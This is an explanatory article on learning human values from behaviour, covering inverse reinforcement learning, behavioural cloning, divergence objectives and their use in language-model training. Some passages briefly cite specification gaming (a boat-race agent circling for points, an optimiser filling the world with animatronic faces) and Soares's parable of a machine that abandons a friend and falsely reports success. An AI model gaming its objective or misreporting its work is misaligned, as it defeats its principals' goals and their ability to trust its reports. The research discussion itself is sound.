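# Training objectives and the values an AI agent infers from human behaviour

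## What it means to learn values from behaviour

Value learning is the area of AI research that studies how machines can infer what people want from evidence about them, instead of receiving a finished goal from a programmer. Most of that evidence is behaviour, such as how someone drives, which of two answers they pick, or when they grab a robot's arm and move it. A learning algorithm turns the evidence into a model by minimising or maximising a quantity called the training objective, which engineers call a loss or cost function when it is minimised. The objective defines success in learning, so algorithms with different objectives can infer different values from the same record of the same person.

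### Rewards, policies and a motorway slip road

Most of the field describes behaviour with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone who makes one decision after another. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a driver merging onto a congested motorway. The state is the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the cars. The actions are the driver's options, which are to brake, hold speed or accelerate. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each combination of state and action, and represents what the driver wants. For example, it might give −1 for every second on the slip road, +10 for a safe merge and −100 for a collision.

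These rewards arrive at different times, so the model needs a way to add them up. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. The value function is the total discounted reward that the driver can expect from a state onwards under a policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a driver who brakes, waits a second and then merges safely collects −1, then −0.9, then 8.1, for a value of 6.2. Forcing a way in at once, with one chance in ten of a collision, has a value of −1. So braking has a negative reward on the first step and still belongs to the better policy. (This technical "value" is a forecast of reward. It has little to do with values in the ordinary sense of what a person holds dear, and the shared word causes a fair amount of confusion.)

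In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and the algorithm searches for a policy with high value. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it.

### Why engineers stopped writing every reward by hand

Arora and Doshi show the difficulty of writing the merging reward directly. An obvious first attempt gives +1 to any action that narrows the difference between the two cars' speeds and −1 to any action that widens it. A car with this reward will match the speed of the traffic, but the reward has no terms for the gaps in front and behind, so the designer has to add them and then tune all the terms against each other. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as a case where it may be hard to write down exactly how the aims trade off.

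As Arora and Doshi grant, a rough reward is good enough for many tasks, but the problems grow as the optimiser becomes more powerful. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train one system to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, and then build a second to produce as many of them as possible. The highest score would go to a world full of animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. Soares attributes the flaw to a goal that specifies the number of happy-looking things but not their size or moral worth, so an optimiser will push size and worth to whatever extreme raises the number. Adding a rule against animatronics would only lead the optimiser to another method that nobody had thought to forbid.

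Weak optimisers already find unintended ways to meet their objectives. Soares cites an evolutionary algorithm from 2002 that was meant to design an oscillating circuit. Instead, it used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites a game-playing agent that circled endlessly in a boat race, collecting points without ever finishing.

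Soares bases a possible solution on an analogy with recognising cats. Nobody can write a formal test for whether a video contains a cat, but engineers can train a recogniser on examples, and perhaps a machine could learn what is valuable in the same indirect way. Soares cautions that a training set can leave out an important dimension as easily as a formula can. In one parable, a classifier meant to spot tanks among trees learns to detect the weather instead, because the photographs with tanks were all taken on a cloudy day.

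The idea of inferring a reward from behaviour is older than these worries about powerful AI. Arora and Doshi report that the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, partly as a scientific tool for modelling humans and animals whose rewards are difficult to specify. Russell also argued that a reward transfers better than a policy, because a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward still describes the agent's goal. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave the problem its standard form, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They also found that a large set of rewards fits any given policy, a difficulty that has persisted in the field ever since.

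Learning values from behaviour can still work well. Arora and Doshi describe an early success in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the inferred reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

### Four things that go by the name of values

A driver follows the car ahead at a distance of eight metres every morning, and a dashboard camera records what the driver *does*. The footage does not establish what the driver *prefers*, which may be to arrive early, to intimidate, or to keep a longer gap that the driver misjudges. The *reward a model assigns* is a set of numbers that an algorithm fitted to the footage, and it may well be high for short gaps. After an hour with the accident statistics, the driver may *endorse on reflection* a gap of forty metres.

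Any two of these can differ. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) studies people who give in to temptation and so act against what they would want on reflection. Soares describes a case in which even a person's sincere approval is misleading. An operator asks a machine to take a friend into hiding. The machine abandons the friend, spends what it saves on the operator and reports that all is well. Because the operator trusts the report, they may prefer what they observe to what they would have observed if the machine had hidden the friend, though hardly anyone would prefer the actual outcome.

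Different strands of research use the word "values" for different items on this list. The dominant strand draws on the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace three families of method to this theory in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. The first is IRL. The second, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to people's comparisons and then trains a policy to score well on it. The third, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. All three assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well, so in practice "values" means preferences, and "preferences" means the fitted function.

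Some researchers want AI to learn more than revealed preferences. Gabriel distinguishes these from informed preferences, which are roughly what a person would choose if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) classes reward learning that tries to remove cognitive biases as an attempt to learn informed preferences. The post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the goal as a utility function for "what humans care about" that is accurate enough for a machine to serve people better than they serve themselves, whereas imitation could at best match them. Soares extends the target to what operators would want if they had more knowledge and more time to think, but warns that a powerful search for persuasive moral arguments may find persuasive but invalid ones.

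Another group of writers treats values as the source of preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and do not hold merely as a means to something else. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of named values and learn from data how far an action serves each value and how much weight a particular person gives it. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, identifies values with mental representations that encode the brain's value function.

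Most papers do not specify which of these they mean. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for them and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. These figures are rough because the annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values, and because the sample came from papers that cite four well-known works on learning from human preferences, which biases it towards preferences. The general pattern is still plausible, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also reports that researchers rarely address the difference between values and preferences explicitly.

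Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about human preferences. Gabriel objects that facts about what people choose, however many, cannot establish what a machine ought to do, because people could be mistaken and because somebody first has to decide whose behaviour goes into the data. They can both be right, since behaviour may be the best evidence of what people want without settling whether a machine should give it to them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) challenges both positions on the grounds that people form some of their preferences while interacting with the machine, so a system can score well on satisfying preferences by shaping them.

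### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Researchers collect several kinds of data about what people want. A demonstration records what a person did in a given situation. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two behaviours. A rating is a score, or a thumbs up or down. In a correction, the person steps in and changes what the machine is doing. For years each kind had its own methods. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a single formula covers most of them, if one treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options.

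Their recipe asks for two ingredients. One is the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ that the person chose from, which may be explicit (two videos on a screen) or implicit (everything the person could have done). The other is a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into a trajectory, meaning a whole course of behaviour by the robot. It is necessary because the reward function scores trajectories, and a shove or a sentence is not a trajectory. The probability that the person picks option $c^*$ is then

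$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

Under Boltzmann rationality, a person is exponentially more likely to choose options with higher reward, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the best one. If one of two trajectories is better by one unit of reward, the person picks it half the time at $\beta = 0$, about 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 95% at $\beta = 3$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the choice becomes a hard constraint, and the robot can discard every reward function under which another option would have been better.

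| Evidence | Options the person chose from | Robot behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The chosen trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The demonstrated trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have made | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | For +1, what the robot did; for −1, what the person expected it to do |
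| Switching off | The off switch, or doing nothing | For off, the path so far and then standing still; for nothing, the path the robot had planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have used | All trajectories that fit the instruction, with equal probability |

The middle column matters because the instructions a person could have given but didn't are also evidence. A robot told "do not go into the water" could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay put would have said so. The meaning of a rating also depends on what the person expected. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people reward and punish relative to their expectations, so a thumbs down means "worse than I thought you would do" rather than a low score on a fixed scale.

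Once every kind of feedback has the same form, a robot can start with a prior belief over reward functions, update it by Bayes' rule after each choice, and multiply together the evidence from different kinds of feedback (provided each choice is independent of the others given the reward). It can also work out which question would be most informative. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the robot knew little about the reward, and that comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. One of their illustrations, a small grid with a rug, suggests why. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal gives the robot evidence about the rug but not about the goal, whereas a demonstration is also evidence against all the paths that don't reach the goal.

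The method's weak point is that researchers have to guess the implicit options. If a driver stays behind a lorry because another car is in the next lane, a model that assumes the driver could have overtaken will infer that the driver prefers to stay behind lorries. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may end up with a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. Milli later proved that, in cases of temptation, a method that models people as simply rational cannot recover what they preferred before the temptation arose, however many of their final choices it is given. Recovering those preferences takes a different kind of data, in which people compare whole menus of options in advance. For recommender systems, Milli uses one strong signal, such as "don't show me this", to estimate how much clicks and shares reveal, instead of treating every click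 as a rational choice.

### The three choices inside any method

Learning values from behaviour requires choosing, explicitly or implicitly, a loss, a behavioural model, and what the agent does with the values it infers.

The loss says how to score a mismatch between the model and the data. Many losses rest on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $P$ gives the probabilities of a driver's actions in some state and $Q$ gives the model's, then

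$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is the average, over actions drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each action is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters. If the driver ($P$) brakes 90% of the time and accelerates 10%, and the model ($Q$) gives each action 50%, then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is about 0.37 and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)$ is about 0.51, using natural logarithms. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to something the driver does, while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)$ heavily penalises one that does something the driver almost never does. Training a model to give high probability to recorded actions amounts to minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$.

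The behavioural model is the assumption that links a person's reward to their actions. Examples include perfect rationality and Boltzmann rationality. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that nobody can infer a reward from a policy without such an assumption. The behavioural model determines whether an action is interpreted as a preference or a mistake.

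Papers often report only how well the model fits, so it is easy to overlook what the agent does with the result. Abbeel and Ng aimed for performance close to the expert's, and showed that their algorithm achieves this even if it never recovers the expert's actual reward. Ambitious value learning needs a reward that stays right when a machine optimises it harder than any person could. Milli also distinguishes reward learning, where a system first infers the reward and then acts on it, from an assistance game, where the system acts while it is still learning and treats the person's reward as an unknown part of its environment. Given the footage of the driver who follows at eight metres, a system that copies the driver will also follow at eight metres, a planner that maximises a fitted reward for short gaps may close to five, and an assistant that is unsure what the driver wants may find it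 worthwhile to ask.

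## Copying what people do or inferring the reward behind it

Someone makes tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on the other 30%. A machine with a long record of these choices now has to make the drink. If it copies the record, it will serve tea on 70% of mornings. If it infers a reward from the record and maximises it, it will serve tea every morning. The better approach depends on why the person sometimes chose coffee, which the record doesn't show.

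### Copying by maximum likelihood

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to give high probability to the actions that people took, in the situations where they took them. Given a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of situations $s$ and actions $a$, it looks for the policy

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Engineers usually minimise the negative of this average, called the log loss. Suppose the machine serves tea with probability $q$. Its average log probability is $0.7\ln q + 0.3\ln(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals −0.611. A coin flip scores −0.693. A machine that always served tea would score minus infinity, because it gives no probability to something the person did on three mornings in ten. The coin flip's shortfall of 0.082 from the maximum is the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ from the person's choices to the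 coin flip. Even a perfect copy has a log loss above zero, because the person's choices vary and the policy has no information to predict each morning's choice.

Cloning dates back to at least 1988, when the self-driving system ALVINN learned to mimic human drivers (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*). Supervised fine-tuning applies the same method to language models. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the tokens in the example answers.

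### Two ways past a tree

Log loss can fail badly when a policy is too simple to match what people do. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, imagine experts who pass a tree on the left half the time and on the right half the time. The learner's policy is a bell curve of fixed width over steering angles, with a single peak that can be at any angle. If the experts steer 20 degrees left or 20 degrees right, the bell curve that gives their actions the highest probability peaks at the average, which is straight ahead, so the learner drives into the tree.

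The order of the distributions in the KL divergence affects how the learner copies varied behaviour. Cloning minimises forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$, where $P$ is people's behaviour and $Q$ is the learner's. Forward KL is infinite if the learner never does something that people sometimes do, but it has no separate penalty for actions that nobody took. Training on it spreads the policy over everything in the record, and sometimes over the gaps between recorded actions. Reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)$, is infinite if the learner does something people never do, but leaving out half of what people do increases it only a little. Training on it tends to make the learner settle on one habit, such as always passing a tree on the same side when people pass it on both.

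Ke and colleagues reduced the problem to one situation with three actions, of which the expert takes the first two equally often and never takes the third. The learner can always take the first, always take the second, or use a mixture that includes some of the third. If the mixture gives 40% to each of the expert's actions and 20% to the third, its forward KL is 0.22 and its reverse KL is infinite. Either single-action policy has an infinite forward KL and a reverse KL of 0.69. A learner that minimises forward KL therefore chooses the mixture, while one that minimises reverse KL chooses a single action.

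Forward and reverse KL can disagree about the best policy only when the learner can't match people exactly. When it can, both divergences are zero at the same policy, and the drinks machine will serve 70% tea and 30% coffee under either. If the machine could make only one kind of drink, forward KL would be infinite for both tea and coffee, so it couldn't guide the choice. Reverse KL would favour tea, at 0.36 against 1.20 for coffee. A language model gives every possible next token its own probability, so it can represent a two-way split and is less likely than a bell curve to average the two options and steer into the tree.

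Ke and colleagues argue that imitating one of the expert's habits is enough for many tasks. This is plausible for steering around a tree, where either side is safe as long as the agent doesn't go down the middle. It is riskier for learning values, because minimising reverse KL drops the less common behaviour whether it was a mistake or reflected something the person cared about.

### When small errors add up

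The cloning loss scores a policy only in the situations the demonstrator reached. A cloned driving policy that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps. After the first mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, such as halfway onto the verge, and the data contains no example of how to get back. More mistakes become likely, and they take the car further from anything in the data, a problem researchers call compounding error.

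The DAgger algorithm addresses this problem by letting the learner act, asking the expert what they would have done in the situations the learner reached, and retraining on the original data plus the expert's answers. This works if the expert is available to answer.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, does not query the expert during training. The learner first acts in the environment. A classifier called the discriminator then learns to distinguish the learner's situations and actions from the expert's. Reinforcement learning trains the learner on a reward that is high when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as expert-like, and the cycle repeats until the discriminator does no better than chance. A car on the verge gets a low reward even if its steering there is sensible, because the expert was never on the verge.

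Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a decomposition that isolates what cloning leaves out. Let $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ be how often the expert and the learner visit each situation, and $\mu_E$ and $\mu_\pi$ how often they visit each combination of situation and action. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_E\|\mu_\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_E\|\rho_\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

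The last term is the cloning loss, up to a constant. Cloning omits the term before it, which measures whether the learner visits the same states as the expert.

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) expresses the main imitation methods in this common form. Two of them, AIRL and FAIRL, are adversarial methods that differ from GAIL in the reward they compute from the discriminator.

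| Method | What training compares | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Actions, in situations the expert reached | Forward KL |
| DAgger | Actions, in situations the expert or earlier versions of the learner reached | Forward KL |
| GAIL | Situations and actions together | Jensen–Shannon, which compares each distribution with the average of the two |
| AIRL | Situations and actions together | Reverse KL |
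| FAIRL | Situations and actions together | Forward KL |

Adversarial methods were known to beat cloning when demonstrations are scarce. This could be because they match the situations the expert visits, or because they avoid the forward KL that cloning uses. To separate these explanations, Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, which matches situations but keeps forward KL. They trained simulated walking bodies on 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations. With four demonstrations of a four-legged "ant", cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. Matching the expert's situations can therefore explain the gap, but the direction of the divergence can't.

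This fits with the tree example, because the experts in these tests were programs trained by reinforcement learning and faced nothing like a choice between left and right. Ghasemipour and colleagues say that testing whether it helps to settle on one habit would require experts with several habits. The margin over cloning also comes partly from the set-up. They kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, which is standard in this literature but leaves cloning very little data.

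Adversarial training has its own problems. Ke and colleagues found that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, like forward KL, often blends behaviours that should stay separate, so GAIL can hit the tree too. In their walking tests, training was slow and got stuck until they added the true reward with a weight of 0.2, but real imitation problems don't provide that reward. When GAIL succeeds completely, the discriminator does no better than chance and its reward is flat, so the engineer has a policy but no account of what the expert was trying to achieve.

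### Choosing one reward among many

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward behind people's behaviour. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so every IRL objective needs a rule for choosing among them, and this rule differs between objectives.

**Maximum margin.** Ng and Russell's early algorithm considered the reward functions that make the observed behaviour optimal and selected one under which departing from that behaviour would lose the most reward. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich developed the idea in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006). Their method finds small weights under which the demonstrated path beats every alternative by a margin that grows with how much the alternative differs from it. A slack term allows for demonstrations that no reward can satisfy.

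The drinker needs the slack, since they sometimes choose tea over coffee and sometimes coffee over tea. Let $g$ be the reward of tea minus the reward of coffee, and let the designer ask for a margin of 1. Leaving aside the mild penalty on large weights, the method minimises

$$0.7\max(0,\,1-g) + 0.3\max(0,\,1+g)$$

The minimum is at $g = 1$, and it would still be there if the person chose tea 51% or 99% of the time. The size of the gap depends on the margin the designer chose, not on how often the person chose tea. Maximum margin methods therefore suit an expert who is nearly always right, but for anyone less reliable they discard information about how often the person makes each choice.

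**Feature matching.** Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the expected discounted total of each feature under $\pi$. If the learner's totals are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's and $w$ has length at most 1, then the learner's value is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, whatever $w$ is. Their algorithm can therefore match an expert's performance without finding the expert's reward.

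The algorithm finds the weights under which the expert most outperforms every policy found so far, trains an optimal policy for those weights, and repeats until no weights give the expert much of an advantage. For the drinker, the features are "tea" and "coffee", with averages of 0.7 and 0.3. If the algorithm starts with a policy that always serves coffee, the expert's advantage is largest under weights that favour tea, so the next policy always serves tea. Using the tea policy on 70% of mornings and the coffee policy on 30% matches the averages exactly, so the algorithm stops. The result is the same 70/30 split that cloning produces, but it comes from mixing two policies that each serve a single drink.

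Feature matching hardly determines a reward, because the weights at each round only show where the learner still falls short. Its guarantee also covers only rewards built from the listed features. Many different policies can also have the same feature totals. For example, serving tea for the first 21 days of a 30-day month and coffee for the last nine gives the same undiscounted counts as choosing at random each morning, with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of coffee, gives on average, but the person would notice the difference.

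**Maximum entropy.** Ziebart and colleagues resolved this last ambiguity in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Of all the distributions over courses of behaviour $\tau$ that match the expert's features, they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

$$P_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'}\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(\tau'))$$

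which is Boltzmann rationality with parameter 1. So a principle about making as few extra assumptions as possible leads to the same formula as a model of a noisy chooser. Writing $\hat\phi$ for the average features of the demonstrations, the average log-likelihood and its gradient are

$$L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\hat\phi - \log Z(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \hat\phi - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_\theta}[\phi(\tau)]$$

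The gradient is the demonstrated features minus their expected values under the model. Training raises the weight of anything people do more often than the model predicts and lowers the weight of anything they do less often. With a gap of zero, the model predicts tea on half of all mornings. The person chose it on 70%, so the gradient is 0.2 and the gap grows. At a gap of 0.2, the model predicts 55% and the gradient is 0.15. The gap stops growing at $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, when the prediction reaches 70%. Unlike the margin method's gap, this one depends on the frequencies. It also depends on the Boltzmann parameter, and would be half as large if that were 2.

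Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed precisely how maximum entropy IRL relates to cloning. With unlimited data, it gives the same answer as maximum likelihood over the policies that its rewards can produce. With finite data, this holds exactly if the outcome of every action is certain. If outcomes are partly random, as in traffic, luck affects a finite record, and the two objectives differ by a correction term. They also showed that, for linear rewards, the excess KL divergence falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for IRL were of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the bound took four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

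Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method, **Bayesian IRL**, keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. Like the robot in Jeon and colleagues' scheme, it starts with a prior over rewards and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the machine has seen only ten mornings, seven with tea and three with coffee, and its prior for the gap is a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior average for the gap is about 0.6, and there is still a 14% chance that the person prefers coffee. After 1,000 mornings at the same ratio, the average is about 0.84 and that chance is negligible. The prior determines which rewards are favoured when data are scarce, and also wherever more data wouldn't help. If an agent needs one reward to act on, it can use the posterior average.

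### Tea every morning, or on seven mornings in ten

The maximum entropy model with a gap of 0.85 exactly matches the person's 70/30 split between tea and coffee, but an agent that maximises this reward will always serve tea. With coffee's reward set to zero, always serving tea yields 0.85 a morning, while serving 70/30 yields an average of 0.59. Any gap above zero has the same result, so a person who chose tea 51% of the time would never get coffee again. This happens because the inference assumes the person chooses noisily, while the agent always picks the option with the higher reward.

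Whether this is a mistake depends on where the noise came from. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes two accounts of the noise. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice assume that each option carries a private bonus that changes from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever option is best at the time. The entropy account used in IRL assumes that the person has steady tastes and is also rewarded for spreading their choices across options. If the changing bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but skewed, the two accounts imply the same choice probabilities in every situation, so they cannot be told apart from any record of choices.

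But they recommend different drinks. Suppose the person's tastes shift with their mood. Choosing their own drink each morning gives them an average reward of 1.20, including the effect of mood. If a machine that can't see their mood chooses instead, they average 0.85 when it always serves tea and 0.59 when it copies them by serving drinks at random in a 70/30 split. Asking the person is best, and always serving tea is better than copying because it matches what they would have picked on 70% of mornings rather than 58%.

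If the person likes variety, the entropy bonus is part of what they value, and it is worth 0.61 a morning at 70/30 and nothing under constant tea. The total is then 1.20 for 70/30 and 0.85 for constant tea, so cloning gives the right behaviour and the agent that dropped the bonus is wrong. Kang's equations imply that an agent that keeps the bonus when it optimises will also reproduce 70/30.

A simpler possibility is that the person made coffee by mistake because the tins look alike. In that case, always making tea is right, and cloning will repeat the mistake three mornings in ten. Another is that the person drinks coffee whenever they have slept badly, and the record leaves sleep out. Both methods are then wrong, and adding sleep to the record would fix both. The frequencies are the same in each of these cases, so choosing between the methods requires a fact about the person that the frequencies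 don't contain.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the observation that the logarithm of a cloned policy is itself a reward that explains the policy under the maximum entropy model. For the drinker, this reward is −0.36 for tea and −1.20 for coffee, a difference of 0.85. The paper proves that this reward is enough to compare the values of two policies, as long as the workings of the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

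Copying behaviour stops being enough when circumstances change. If someone turns left out of the bedroom to reach the kettle, a policy cloned from their behaviour will make left turns likely, and a reward defined as the logarithm of that policy will favour them too. If somebody then moves the kettle to the right, that reward will still favour turning left, whereas a reward for reaching the kettle would still be correct. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) deals with route planning, which has the same need on a larger scale because roads close and destinations differ. The strongest case for inferring a reward is therefore Russell's point that it can carry over to a changed environment. Finding the right reward takes further assumptions, since the original behaviour fits both a reward for turning left and a reward for reaching the kettle.

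### Whether language models need an inferred reward

Fine-tuning on example answers is cloning, so the choice between copying behaviour and inferring its reward also arises for language models. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process in which everything is known except the reward. Given "The color of the sky", a model adds "is" and then "blue", and each new situation is the old text plus one token. They argue that helpfulness or the quality of a summary is too hard to write as a formula, so engineers have to learn the reward from human data.

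Training a language model may not require learning the reward separately. Adding a token to a text has a deterministic outcome, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's equivalence holds on finite data under that condition. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) also proved, in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions, fitting a reward and optimising it (with an entropy bonus) leads to the same solution as fitting the policy directly. They cite the data processing inequality, which implies that passing human data through a reward model can lose information about people but can't add any, and the policy's own samples don't add any either.

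Compounding error is a weaker reason to use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for language models than for driving. A language model does condition on its own earlier mistakes, and Wulfmeier and colleagues report that IRL helped more on datasets with longer answers. But an ordinary language model can't delete a token the way a driver can learn to steer back onto the road. They give this as the reason that training on the model's own samples improved accuracy only minimally over IRL on a fixed dataset.

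Their main experiments used that cheaper, fixed-dataset form. Its loss for each token is

$$\lambda\big(v(s) + \log\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma\,v(s')\big)^2 - \log\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $v$ is an estimate of the value of the text before ($s$) and after ($s'$) the token. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning, and $\lambda = 0$ gives it back exactly. The squared term ties the probability of each token to how the value changes, which lets information about the rest of the answer affect the choice of a single token. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, on tasks that included summarisation and school mathematics, Wulfmeier and colleagues found small gains in performance and larger gains in the diversity of the answers. For their smallest model, each update took 196 milliseconds instead of 189. GAIL was much harder to run, and on one family of models they struggled to keep it stable at all.

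They also tested whether the implied rewards correlated with measures of output quality, this time including some of the model's own samples in training. On summaries, the total reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared with −0.05 for a reward derived from ordinary fine-tuning. On mathematics the correlation was only 0.17, perhaps because the accuracy score depends only on the final number. The models were small by current standards, so the results are early evidence that demonstrations contain some reward information that plain cloning does not use.

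Swamy and colleagues tried to explain why, given their theorem, learning a reward first so often works better than training a policy directly. Their experiments used human comparisons of summaries instead of demonstrations, though they expect the same logic to hold for both. They trained a reward model and a policy from the same starting point on the same data, then used the reward model to rank fresh samples from the policy and trained the policy on the best and worst. This worked better than direct training and, with no new human data, even improved policies that had already been trained directly. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for fresh samples barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples simply make the optimisation easier.

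The one explanation their tests did not rule out is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A simple reward is quick to learn, and optimising it limits the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas direct training has to search all policies. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports this explanation. The explanation is also compatible with the theorem, because a good reward can be easier to learn from the data than a good policy even when the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions. Reward inference should therefore help most where good answers are easy to recognise and hard to produce, and may add little elsewhere.

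Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) test the idea directly on demonstrations in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Their method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. A discriminator learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's answers using only these numbers, and its output serves as the reward, much as in GAIL. The figures below are the percentages of decided comparisons that each model won against its own starting model, with a language model as the judge.

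| Model and data | Fine-tuning alone | PARED alone | Fine-tuning, then PARED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4,000 demonstrations | 79.0 | 72.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen, 500 demonstrations | 57.9 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| Gemma, 4,000 demonstrations | 50.1 | 51.7 | 61.8 |
| Qwen, a different set of prompts, 4,000 demonstrations | 56.1 | 71.7 | 66.6 |

Adding the inferred reward after fine-tuning helped in all four settings. Using it instead of fine-tuning gave mixed results, worse in the first row and best of all in the last. Despite the paper's title, another AI model wrote the demonstrations, so the experiment tests imitation of a stronger model's answers. It is still unknown whether the gains carry over to human writing.

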